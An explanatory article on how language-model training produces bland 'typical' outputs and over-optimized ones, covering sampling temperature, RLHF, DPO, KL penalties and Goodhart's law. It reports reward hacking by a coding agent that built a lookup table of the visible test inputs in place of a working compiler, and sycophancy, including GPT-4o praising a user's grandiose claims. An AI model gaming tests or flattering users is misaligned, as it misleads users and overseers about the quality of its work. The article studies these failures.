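# Typical-output failures and over-optimization failures in language models

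## How language models are trained, and two ways they go wrong

A typical-output failure occurs when a language model favours what is common or most probable over what is apt, varied or true. Examples include bland prose and a consensus answer to a question on which people disagree. Such failures suggest that the model has stayed too close to ordinary text. An over-optimization failure comes from raising a measured score past the point where the score tracks what people wanted. For example, a chatbot may flatter its users because flattery earned high ratings in training. This kind of failure suggests that training has pushed the model too far from ordinary text. The two kinds overlap a good deal, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of how developers build these models.

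### Predicting and sampling text

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In pretraining, developers run the model on a very large text corpus and adjust its weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. A model with only this training is called a base model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on the later stages of training, stresses that a base model continues a user's text rather than answering it. Given an exam question, it may produce the answer or the next question on the exam.

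The probability of a whole output y after a prompt x, written π(y | x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given everything before it. To turn probabilities into text, software usually draws one token at random according to them, appends it and repeats. Most systems first adjust the probabilities with a setting called temperature. In the formula that *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) gives, each probability goes to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and the results are then rescaled to sum to one:

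$$p_T(v) = \frac{p(v)^{1/T}}{\sum_u p(u)^{1/T}}$$

Suppose three candidate tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged. A temperature of 0.5 squares them, which gives about 78%, 20% and 2% after rescaling so that they sum to 100%. A temperature of 2 takes their square roots, which gives about 47%, 33% and 19% after the same rescaling. As the temperature approaches 0, the chance of picking the most likely token approaches 100%, and as the temperature rises without limit, all tokens become equally likely. Using a temperature below 1 is a form of sharpening, which means shifting probability from unlikely outputs to likely ones.

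Both extremes cause problems. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) reports that searching for the most probable text produced repetition and overly generic language, while sampling with no cut-off sometimes drew from the unreliable tail of the distribution. One such sample contained the invented word "umidauda", which seemed to name a species of bird. Practitioners therefore treat temperature as a trade-off between reliability and diversity, and according to *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026), they still mostly settle on one fixed value. That paper finds that when a system gets several attempts at each question, mixing temperatures across the attempts usually brings only modest gains over a single temperature tuned to the number of attempts. Any measurement of how varied a model's answers are depends partly on the temperature, which someone chose after training.

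### From base model to assistant and agent

Everything after pretraining is called post-training. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a good example because its developers published the data and intermediate versions from every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that training the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days, with about 47 for pretraining and its extensions and about 9 for post-training. Although post-training is much shorter, it accounts for most of the difference between a text predictor and a usable assistant.

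Post-training begins with supervised fine-tuning, or SFT. Developers collect instructions paired with good responses and train the model to imitate the responses. As in pretraining, the training raises the probability of the next token, but on different text. After SFT, the model answers questions instead of continuing them.

Next comes preference training. Judges compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), whose roots Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces to economics, philosophy and optimal control, developers use these comparisons to train a second network, the reward model. It gives each answer a numerical score r. Under the usual assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

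$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a two-point lead means a chance of about 88%. In reinforcement learning, the language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the language model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Early RLHF systems used proximal policy optimization (PPO) for this. The reward model's score is a proxy reward, meaning that it stands in for the quality people want, and it can be wrong.

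Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same goal but a simpler method. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, explains that DPO trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, with no separate reward model or reinforcement learning loop. The preferences may come from another language model instead of from people. Olmo 3, for example, uses DPO, and people did not judge most of its pairs. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), 125,000 pairs came from a heuristic for guessing which answer is better, another 125,000 from a process in which the model GPT-4.1 acted as judge, and 10,000 from longer conversations.

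The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. A program checks the outcome, such as whether a mathematical answer matches the known solution or whether code passes its tests. RLVR suits tasks with many steps, and developers use it to train agents, which search, run commands and edit files before the program scores the result.

Real models fit these three categories (base models, instruction-tuned models and RL-trained agents) only roughly. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in the late part of Olmo 3's base training, so even the base model had seen some assistant-like text. Their chat model, Olmo 3 Instruct, went through RLVR as well as SFT and DPO. But they also released a model that allows an unusually clean comparison, Olmo 3 RL-Zero, which they trained by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model.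 Because there was no SFT or DPO in between, researchers can study the effect of the rewards more or less on its own.

### The KL penalty

A reward model is only reliable on answers somewhat like those it learned from. If training pushes the language model far from its starting point, the scores may stop meaning much. Developers therefore often charge the model for departing from a reference model, usually the version from which reward training began. The measure of departure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. To estimate it, one samples answers from the model in training, takes the logarithm of the probability that this model gives each answer, subtracts the logarithm of the probability that the reference model gives it, and averages. Identical distributions have a divergence of zero. With π for the model in training, π_ref for the reference model and β for the strength of the penalty,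 the objective is

$$\max_{\pi} \; \Big( \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \Big)$$

averaged over the prompts x. In words: expected reward, minus β times the divergence from the reference model. The objective has an exact solution, which multiplies each output's reference probability by a factor that grows with its reward.

A rough calculation shows that the penalty can be easy to outweigh. Suppose a model always gives one particular answer to a prompt, and the reference model gave that answer 1% of the time. The divergence is the natural logarithm of 100, or about 4.6. In *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training, Lambert mentions a β of 0.05 in one current open-source library. At that value, the penalty for complete collapse onto a single answer is about 0.23 points of reward, while a correct answer might earn one point and a wrong one nothing. The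 penalty also discourages good departures from the reference model as much as bad ones, and it does not repair faults the reference model already has.

The first RLHF system for language models had an automatic controller that raised β when the model drifted past a target and lowered it when the model stayed too close. Later developers mostly chose a small fixed β, and many recipes for reasoning models dropped the penalty. Lambert notes that recent recipes for agents, including those for GLM-5 and the Kimi models from K2 to K3, also omit it. When Lambert's group trained TMax, a command-line terminal agent, a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the group set β to zero. Conclusions that depend on the penalty therefore apply more directly to chat models from preference training than to current agents.

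Developers feel able to drop it partly because a program is harder to exploit than a reward model. Lambert considers verifiable rewards much less prone to over-optimization. They probably are less prone, but a test suite is still a proxy for working software.

### The same joke, and a compiler that does not compile

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the first kind of failure with a request for a joke about coffee. Asked five times, the model gives the same reply each time: "Why did the coffee file a police report? Because it got mugged!" Each reply is acceptable on its own. The fault appears only across repeated requests, because the model never tells the many other jokes that would have done as well. Researchers use the term "mode collapse" for this concentration on very few of the acceptable answers.

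An example of the second kind is reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a written specification and a set of visible tests, and kept back further tests that combine the same features in realistic ways. One agent had to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a machine can run. It produced 2,900 lines of code built around a lookup table of the visible test inputs. A program like this can pass the visible tests without compiling anything, but it is useless on any input outside the table.

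Over-optimization can happen during training or while a trained model searches for a solution. In this experiment, the agent's weights stayed fixed, and it optimized for the proxy (passing the visible tests) by repeatedly revising its code. Earlier training on similar rewards may have made such shortcuts more likely, but the experiment does not show whether it did.

### Output and process

"Typical" describes how an output compares with others that the model, or people, might have produced. "Over-optimized" describes the process that produced the output, in which a score kept rising after the quality it was supposed to measure had stopped rising with it. An output can therefore be both typical and over-optimized.

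The coffee joke may well be both a typical-output failure and an over-optimization failure. Zhang and colleagues found that, among answers human raters had marked as equally correct, the raters favoured those whose wording was more probable under a base model. If raters prefer familiar text, a reward model learns that preference, and training on its scores amplifies it. Training too hard on those scores then yields the most familiar joke. But a base model at a temperature near zero would also repeat a single joke, without any reward being involved, because the software picks the most likely token every time. The transcripts from the two models could therefore be identical.

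Over-optimized outputs can also be strange. Lambert's chapter *Over Optimization* mentions models that repeat rare tokens because a quirk of the reward model gives those tokens high scores. The invented bird "umidauda" is strange too, but it came from unrestricted sampling, where there was no score to exploit. Strangeness is therefore no more useful than blandness for identifying the process that produced an output.

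In agents, too, it is hard to distinguish exploitation from incompetence. Zhao and colleagues define reward hacking as the gap between an agent's pass rates on the visible and hidden tests, and they find larger gaps in less capable models. But a weak model might fail the hidden tests simply because it cannot make the parts of a large program work together, so the gap reflects both. The lookup table is better evidence of exploitation, because it is hard to see why anyone honestly trying to write a compiler would build one.

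To learn about the process, researchers have to change something and see whether the behaviour changes. They can raise the temperature, compare the model before and after a stage of training, or repeat a stage with different preference data.

### What it would mean for one kind to dominate

The kind of failure that dominates in base models, in instruction-tuned models and in RL-trained agents depends on what "dominate" means, and the word has at least three reasonable senses here.

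It could mean frequency, the share of answers on some stated set of tasks in which each failure occurs. This is the easiest sense to measure, but the result depends a lot on the choice of tasks. A benchmark of jokes will show repetition and a benchmark of programming will show test-gaming, however the models behave in general use.

Failures differ in how much harm they do. A stale joke does its reader almost none. In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model extremely sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice. In an exchange that Lambert reproduces, a user reported feeling like both "god" and a "prophet", and the model praised the claim as powerful. Few users write such things, but encouraging one who does may have serious consequences, so a rare failure could easily do most of the damage.

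Or it could mean explanation, in the sense of how much of the observed behaviour would disappear if one removed a given cause. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* offers evidence of this kind. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the model's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubles during DPO and stays up through RLVR, so more than half of the rate after DPO arose in that stage. The preference data also mattered, since training only on the heuristic pairs gave a higher rate than training only on the GPT-judged ones. These results locate the change quite well, but they do not yet show over-optimization, because the pairs might have taught agreement directly, without any score being optimized beyond the range where it was useful.

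Two causes can each explain most of the same behaviour, so their shares need not add up to 100%. In Zhang and colleagues' account, raters' preference for familiar text affects a model only once training optimizes for it, and optimization would not favour familiar text so strongly without that preference. Removing either the preference or the optimization should therefore remove much of the repetition, and there would be no good way to single out one of them as the real cause.

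## What counts as a typical output, and how base models fail

People who complain that a language model gives average answers may mean any of five things, and a base model does only some of them. Suppose 100 people say what rate a new tax should have. Fifty-five say 10%, twenty say 20%, fifteen say 30% and ten say 40%. The mean is 18%, a rate that nobody proposed. The mode, or most common answer, is 10%, which is also the majority answer because more than half of the people chose it. A blend is the prose counterpart of the mean. For example, "a modest rate, somewhere in the teens, with room to rise" draws on all four groups' answers without stating any group's view. The last sense is the typical set. If you repeatedly pick one of these people at random and record their answer, nearly every long run of answers will be about 55% answers of "10%", 20% answers of "20%", 15% answers of "30%" and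 10% answers of "40%". The typical set consists, roughly, of the runs with those proportions.

The mode and the majority answer can differ when people answer in their own words. Suppose 70% of people answer yes, in 70 equally common wordings, and the other 30% all write "No". Each wording of yes has a 1% share, so the mode is "No", although the majority answer is yes. Finding the majority answer requires grouping the outputs by meaning before counting them, which software that looks for the most probable string does not do.

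### A hundred coin flips

*Locally Typical Sampling* (Meister, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference between the mode and the typical set with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. In 100 flips, the mode, or most probable sequence, is 100 heads. Its probability is 0.6¹⁰⁰, or about 6.5 × 10⁻²³, roughly 11 million times that of any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails. But there are about 1.4 × 10²⁸ sequences with exactly 60 heads, and only one with 100. Sequences with between 50 and 70 heads together have about 97% of the probability, so 100 flips will usually produce one of them and almost never the mode.

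The formal definition uses surprise, the negative logarithm of an outcome's probability. Entropy, H, is the average surprise per flip. A sequence y of length T belongs to the typical set if its own surprise per flip is within a small margin ε of H:

$$\left| -\frac{1}{T}\log_2 p(y) - H \right| < \varepsilon$$

For this coin, H is 0.97 bits per flip. The all-heads sequence has a surprise of 0.74 bits per flip, so it is too predictable to be in the typical set for any ε below about 0.23.

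Bell, Mudireddy and colleagues (2024) prove in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* that as a text sampled from a language model gets longer, its average surprise per token approaches the average entropy of the model's token distributions. Long sampled texts are therefore all typical in the technical sense, but they need not be bland. A text full of odd turns is still typical if they occur about as often as the model's probabilities imply.

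Regression to the mean is a separate effect, though people sometimes use the phrase for bland output. Francis Galton used the idea in the 1880s to describe the heights of parents and children. If the two correlate at 0.5 and parents are 10 centimetres above average, their children will average only about 5 centimetres above it. Heights can still vary as much in the new generation as in the old, because some children of middling parents turn out very tall or very short. Galton's effect therefore does not involve the loss of variety that occurs when a model settles on one answer.

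How much variety a model loses depends on how the software chooses among the model's probabilities. The table shows how often, in percent, each answer would appear if the model had learned the shares in the tax survey perfectly.

| Answer | Sampling at temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Always the top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% tax | 55 | 81 | 100 |
| 20% tax | 20 | 11 | 0 |
| 30% tax | 15 | 6 | 0 |
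| 40% tax | 10 | 3 | 0 |

Someone who asks 20 times has an 88% chance of getting the least common answer at least once at temperature 1, a 42% chance at temperature 0.5, and no chance if the software always picks the most likely answer. Sampling reproduces the disagreement, and sharpening replaces it with the majority view. Neither produces a compromise, so no column contains the mean of 18%.

### Does learning from everyone make a model average?

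A natural argument for why a base model has to be bland is that training makes it match text by all sorts of people as closely as possible, and the closest match to many different people is their average, so its answers will be average.

The weakest premise is the one about the closest match, because what counts as closest depends on the training loss. If a model had to name one tax rate and paid the square of its error, the best choice would indeed be the mean, 18%. A language model instead pays the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. With p for the true distribution and q for the model's, the expected loss is

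$$\mathbb{E}_{p}[-\log q] = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

The model cannot change the entropy H(p), and the KL divergence is zero only when q equals p. The loss is therefore lowest when the model gives every answer its true share, so pretraining penalizes a model for neglecting minority answers. In the tax example, a model that matches the true shares has an expected loss of 1.17 (using natural logarithms). The sharpened distribution in the temperature 0.5 column has a loss of 1.35, and a model that put all its probability on the top answer would have an infinite loss.

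There is still averaging of a kind. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, describe an idealized learner with unlimited data from k experts, each equally likely to label any given input. The distribution with the lowest loss is the plain average of the experts' distributions:

$$\bar f(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x)$$

But this is an average of probabilities, not of answers. Adding an expert with an eccentric view adds one low-probability answer to the list. The other answers stay the same and become only slightly less likely.

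A prompt also carries information about who is writing, so the relevant population isn't always "everyone", contrary to the argument. Suppose cardiologists write 5% of the texts that discuss some heart condition, and they are 50 times as likely as the other writers to use a certain opening sentence. By Bayes' rule, a text with that opening has a 72% chance of being by a cardiologist, and a well-trained model should continue it accordingly. Zhang and colleagues found signs of this in small models trained on records of chess games. The models' internal representations reflected who was playing as well as who was winning, though nobody had labelled the players' strength. A question with no context gives far fewer clues about the writer, so the relevant population is broad and the argument for average answers is stronger.

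The qualifier "as closely as possible" also matters because a model may be unable to learn everything in its data. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) prove a simple result about such models in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* Suppose there are n kinds of situation, and a different step makes progress in each. Writers take the right step with probability 1 − p, and with probability p they do something easy that fits every situation, such as restating a fact. A model that cannot tell the situations apart does best by giving the easy step probability p and dividing the rest evenly, so each useful step gets (1 − p)/n. With p at 30% and five kinds of situation, each useful step gets 14%, so the model's top choice is the restatement even though the writers made progress 70% of the time. This is probably the most plausible way for imitation to produce dull text. The model gives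 the generic continuation because it cannot work out which specific one belongs.

A model that cannot tell one context from another is dull because it has learned too little, and a more capable model would be less dull. But poor learning cannot explain everything. In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) found that instruction-tuned models use some phrases over 1,000 times as often as people do, whereas an average of human text would contain them at the human rate. The argument that models are dull because they average human text therefore mostly fails for a base model sampled at temperature 1. It is stronger when the software sharpens the probabilities or when the model cannot tell contexts apart.

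### Searching for the most probable text

Taken to its limit, sharpening means choosing the single most probable output. Researchers once considered this the correct way to use a model, but there are far too many possible outputs to check them all, so practical systems used beam search, which builds text from left to right and keeps only a fixed number of the best partial outputs at each step.

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found a way to identify the most probable translation under a system trained only to predict text. Each added token multiplies a translation's probability by a number below one, so their exact search could abandon any partial translation already less probable than the best complete one it had found. When they used it to translate 2,169 English sentences into German, the most probable translation was empty for 51.8% of them. On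 BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations, exact search scored 2.1, while beam search with ten candidates scored 30.3. Beam search did well largely because it failed to find the most probable translation, which happened for 57.7% of the sentences.

Stahlberg and Byrne blamed the model, which they thought was biased towards short translations. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel argue in *MAP's not dead yet* (2023) that even a perfect model could behave this way. Suppose a scientific paper has 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts, and that a few of the training examples contain one of ten junk outputs instead, such as an empty string. Each good abstract has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹. If junk makes up even one example in a trillion, each junk output has a probability of 10⁻¹³, which is far higher than that of any good abstract. A search for the mode would therefore always return junk,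 even though sampling would return it only once in a trillion tries on average. The empty string is more probable than any single good abstract because, like the word "No" in the earlier example, it has only one wording.

As the explanation predicts, empty modes are most common where there are many good answers. Yoshida and colleagues searched for the exact mode of the base model LLaMA-7B on 1,000 instructions, and it was empty for 70.7% of them. Most of the instructions with a non-empty mode asked for a fact with a single answer. Two versions of the model trained further on complete responses had empty modes for only 16% and 7.7% of prompts. High-probability outputs can also be good. When the search allowed only outputs of a given length, the most probable translations and story endings were nearly all fluent if the length was enough for a sentence, though Yoshida and colleagues could only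 test lengths up to 12 tokens.

When a base model writes longer text by taking the most probable token at every step, which is called greedy decoding, it usually falls into a loop. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, the base model GPT-2 Large continued 5,000 passages for up to 200 tokens. With greedy decoding, 73.66% of the continuations ended in repetition, compared with 0.28% for human text and 0.22% for unrestricted sampling. Each repetition of a phrase made the next more probable, so loops tended to continue. The greedy text was also far more predictable than human text. Its perplexity, the number of equally likely options that would make each token as hard to guess, was 1.5, compared with 12.4 for human text. The paper conjectures that people seldom write the most probable text because they avoid stating the obvious.

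Looping has two proposed explanations. One is that it comes from repetition in the training text. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023) found that the share of repeated words in the training data strongly influenced looping, and that hiding some of those words from the model during training reduced it. The other is that the network learns circuits for copying earlier text. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) points out that the causal experiments required training new models and so covered only a few, and that nobody had compared a broad set of independently trained ones. The two explanations are compatible, since repetition in the data affects whether copying circuits form.

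Looping still occurs in open reasoning models, which are well past the base stage. Pipis and colleagues gave such models competition mathematics problems and counted a response as looping if some run of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. With greedy decoding, a 1.5-billion-parameter model looped in 30% of its responses, while the larger model whose answers it had learned to imitate looped in 4%. If the smaller model had learned the larger model's distribution perfectly, it would loop no more often, so the gap points to errors in learning. Raising the temperature removed most loops but left the smaller model's responses longer than the larger model's. Developers still rely on this remedy. According to *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026), the documentation for DeepSeek-R1 recommends temperatures between 0.5 and 0.7, and the documentation for Qwen3 advises against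 greedy decoding.

An empty translation is both a typical-output failure and an over-optimization failure. The search uses probability as a score, but probability tracks quality over only part of its range, and maximizing it produces text that no translator would write. A base model can fail this way even if it was never trained with a reward model or reinforcement learning.

### Random numbers, games and poems

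With ordinary sampling, base models produce varied outputs, but later training often removes this variety. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared the Llama-3.1 base model, at 8 and 70 billion parameters, with four versions post-trained in different ways. They asked each model 1,500 times for a random whole number from 0 to 10. The base models came much closer to choosing each number equally often. The post-trained versions were roughly ten times or more further from uniform, as measured by chi-squared, and Meta's instruction-tuned version answered 7 most of the time.

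The base model already produced 7 most often, but by a much smaller margin than the post-trained model. People asked for a random number also favour 7, so the base model had probably learned a human bias that post-training then exaggerated. Adjusting the temperature to account for differences in overall randomness did not remove the gap between the two models.

When the models had to produce ten numbers in a row, the post-trained versions spread them more evenly by avoiding repeats, and some at 70 billion parameters had more even overall frequencies than the base model. Their most common result was a sequence with no repeated number, which random draws would produce about once in 650 attempts. The base model's most common result was three repeats, which is also the most common result for random draws.

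In a game, an opponent can exploit predictability. West and Potts had the models play rock-paper-scissors against a program that could see their probabilities and played the move that would beat their most likely one. A perfectly random player would break even. At 70 billion parameters, the base model was exploitable too, but less so than the post-trained versions. Its losses exceeded its wins by 15 percentage points, compared with 21 to 50 points for theirs.

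For poetry, the researchers held contests on four topics, each with five four-line poems from each of three 70-billion-parameter models, and paid people to compare the poems in pairs. The base model wrote the most original poem in all four contests, the most preferred in one, and the most pleasant in none. Preference correlated with pleasantness (rank correlation 0.34) but hardly at all with originality (−0.08). This suggests that optimizing for ratings would trade originality for pleasantness, but the evidence comes from 60 poems and one family of models. The contests also rewarded each model's best poem, which favours a model whose quality varies widely. The base model's poems had the worst median rank on preference, so a reader who generated only one poem would have been better off with a different model.

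### Common errors and lost rarities

A base model that matches human text will also reproduce its mistakes. If 55% of the texts that answer some question repeat a misconception, the best predictor repeats it 55% of the time, and sampling at temperature 0.5 could raise that to about 81%. The classic test is TruthfulQA (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), which has 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief. The best model tested was truthful on 58% of them, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. That pattern makes sense if the errors come from imitation, because larger models imitate human text more accurately, including its popular falsehoods.

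In Memo Trap, a later test from the Inverse Scaling Prize of 2022 and 2023, models are told to write a well-known saying with an unusual last word. Larger models more often gave the familiar ending anyway. This is a purer typical-output failure than repeating a myth, because the prompt states exactly what the user wants. These results are old and describe models much weaker than current ones, but prediction loss still rewards a model for expecting an error wherever people usually write that error.

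Rare content can also disappear when models train on the output of other models. Suppose a fact appears in one of every 10,000 documents, and a developer samples 10,000 documents from a perfect model to train the next one. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the fact. If so, a successor that matches its data exactly will never mention it, and neither will any model trained on the successor's output. This is very unlikely to happen to common facts. Sharpening makes the loss much faster. In the tax example, one round at temperature 0.5 reduces the least common answer from 10% to about 3%. Training a new model on that output and sharpening again reduces it to 0.1%.

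Shumailov and colleagues reported this effect in *Nature* in 2024 and called it model collapse. Over successive generations, the tails of the original distribution disappeared. Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year that the result depends on discarding the old data. When they added each generation's output to the original human text instead of replacing it, the models did not collapse. Developers keep their human text, so accumulating data looks closer to practice. But the share of model-written text on the web also matters, and a rare fact can become a smaller share of the data without disappearing.

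### When the top answer beats its sources

Favouring the most common answer can also make a model better than the people it learned from. Zhang and colleagues show that plain sampling cannot do this in their idealized setting, because the model's expected score is the average of the experts' scores, which cannot exceed the best expert's score. Lowering the temperature can raise the model's score above that of the best expert, because it acts as a majority vote.

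Suppose every player in a group finds the best move in a chess position 40% of the time and otherwise makes one of six blunders, each with a probability of 10%. A model that imitates them at temperature 1 also plays the best move 40% of the time. At temperature 0.5 it does so 73% of the time, and near zero it always does. Lowering the temperature favors the best move because the errors are spread across six blunders, which makes the best move the most common one. If the players instead all made the same blunder 60% of the time, a model at a temperature near zero would choose that blunder every time.

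Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on models trained on online chess games by players below a fixed rating. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated under 1000 and under 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. Most of the benefit came from a small number of positions. The low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of about two percentage points per move, but in some positions the increase was more than five points, presumably where a blunder would have decided the game.

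A third model, which learned from players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them. The researchers attribute this to less varied moves in its data, which left less scattered error for a vote to cancel. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) states more generally that low temperature removes errors only if they are uncorrelated. It also describes two ways an imitator can outdo its sources without a vote. The imitator can draw on each expert in that expert's own field, or combine knowledge that no single expert had in full.

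Popular misconceptions are correlated errors, so sharpening a model's output distribution makes them worse. A request for a joke has no single best answer that a majority vote could find, so a low temperature only discards good alternatives. This means a low temperature can make a model's jokes worse even if it improves the model's chess.

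## What happens when a proxy is optimized too hard

Searching for the most probable translation returned empty strings because probability is only a rough proxy for quality. A reward model's scores are better proxies because they come from human preferences, but they fail in a similar way if optimized far enough. Both are cases of Goodhart's law, popularly stated as the idea that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The economist Charles Goodhart was writing about monetary policy in 1975 when he observed that a statistical pattern usually breaks down once people try to use it to control something.

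Lambert distinguishes over-optimization from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimized model gets high scores on new prompts too, so scoring it on them with the same reward model will not reveal the problem.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together.

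Regressional Goodhart is the mildest kind of Goodhart failure. Selecting for a high score on an imperfect measure also selects for the difference between the measure and the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Tall candidates will be better than average, but the tallest is probably not the best, because ability also depends on other things. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable because no proxy is exact.

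The word "regressional" refers to regression to the mean, which Galton observed in the heights of parents and their children. Similarly, an answer with an outstanding score usually has less outstanding quality. The term is unrelated to typical outputs, and the answer's wording can be very strange.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization reaches a region where the relationship between the proxy and the goal changes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give an example from language models. If longer answers are always better in a reward model's training data, the reward model may score longer answers higher without limit. Training a language model on those scores then produces answers far longer than anyone wants. This is harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart, because the proxy can work well until optimization reaches such a region.

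Causal Goodhart occurs when an intervention raises the proxy without changing the goal. For example, length might correlate with quality only because informative answers need more words. In that case, padding an answer never improves it, even in small amounts. Similarly, a teacher who alters test results raises the scores without students learning any more.

Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own goals. In a possibly untrue story from colonial India, the authorities paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. In training, the second party could be the model itself, if it worked out how it was scored and manipulated the scoring. In 2022, Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this. The agent that built a compiler around a table of test inputs comes much closer to doing it.

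*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* questions whether all four kinds belong together. It objects that the regressional kind does not seem to be what the original law was about, and that any definition wide enough to include it is very broad. The objection has some force, because in the simplest regressional case the relationship between proxy and goal holds and harder optimization keeps helping, though less than the scores suggest.

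### True value plus error

To see how much less, write the proxy score U of an answer as its true value V plus an error X. Suppose V and X are independent and normally distributed, each with an average of zero. The expected true value of an answer with score u is then

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathrm{Var}(X)}\, u$$

If the two variances are equal, the fraction is one half. A developer who selects for the proxy still raises true value, but by half as much as the proxy score. Suppose V and X both have a standard deviation of 1, and the developer draws 16 answers and keeps the one with the highest score. On average, its score will be about 2.5 and its true value about 1.25. Selecting directly for true value would have given an average of about 1.77.

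This result depends on the tails of the normal distribution, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare. If an answer scores 10 and both parts of the score are normal, a true value of 5 with an error of 5 is about 70 billion times as likely as a true value of 0 with an error of 10, because one very extreme value is much rarer than two fairly extreme ones. A high score is then good evidence of high quality.

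Now suppose that large errors follow a power law, with a density proportional to 1/x³. An error of 10 is then one-eighth as likely as an error of 5, while a true value of 5 is still very rare. An answer with a true value of 0 and an error of 10 is therefore more than 30,000 times as likely as one with a true value of 5 and an error of 5, so selecting for high scores mostly selects answers with large errors.

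A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if a score's errors are independent of true value and have a sufficiently heavier tail, selecting for higher and higher scores eventually leaves average true value where it started. If the errors are sufficiently light-tailed and true value has no upper bound, average true value instead rises without limit.

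A KL penalty may not help when the proxy's error is heavy-tailed. Suppose the proxy overrates one output in a million by 1,000 points. A model that produces this output 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves like the reference model, gains about 10 points of average reward with a KL divergence of only about 0.08 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms). If the proxy overrates one output in ten billion by 100,000 points, producing it 0.01% of the time gains the same 10 points with a divergence of about 0.001 nats. A heavy tail always contains a rarer and larger error to exploit, so the model can gain any amount of reward with an arbitrarily small divergence. Its average true value barely changes, because nearly all of its answers are the same as before. If the error were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average by 10 points would require a divergence of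 at least 50 nats.

Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, although in their model the optimization is useless but does no harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call this the weak form of the law. In the strong form, optimization makes things worse. They prove that which form occurs also depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between measure and goal.

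Kwa and colleagues found evidence that the errors of real reward models are light-tailed. They measured two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat looked approximately normal, and so did the smaller model's scores for random tokens. The larger model's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. The researchers also searched directly for strings that the larger model would score highly. The best one was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02 points.

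I would not take too much comfort from it, though, if "comfort" means expecting true value to keep rising.

The guarantee for light tails also requires the errors to be independent of true value, which they probably are not in practice. If longer answers get inflated scores but become worse past a certain length, then past that length the error grows as true value falls, and no assumption about tails will prevent the decline. A pass-or-fail reward cannot be heavy-tailed because its maximum is 1, but an agent can still get that 1 by cheating.

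### Best-of-n and the over-optimization curve

The simplest way to study such a decline is best-of-n sampling. A model writes n answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the software returns the highest-scoring one. The model's weights stay the same, and increasing n strengthens the optimization.

The KL divergence from ordinary sampling has an exact formula if no two answers tie. Rank all possible answers by score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single sample is equally likely to fall anywhere on this scale, whereas the best of n samples falls at rank u with density nuⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the logarithm of that density gives

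$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For n = 16, this is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.8 nats. It rises to 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10 nats for n = 60,000, so each further nat requires nearly three times as many samples.

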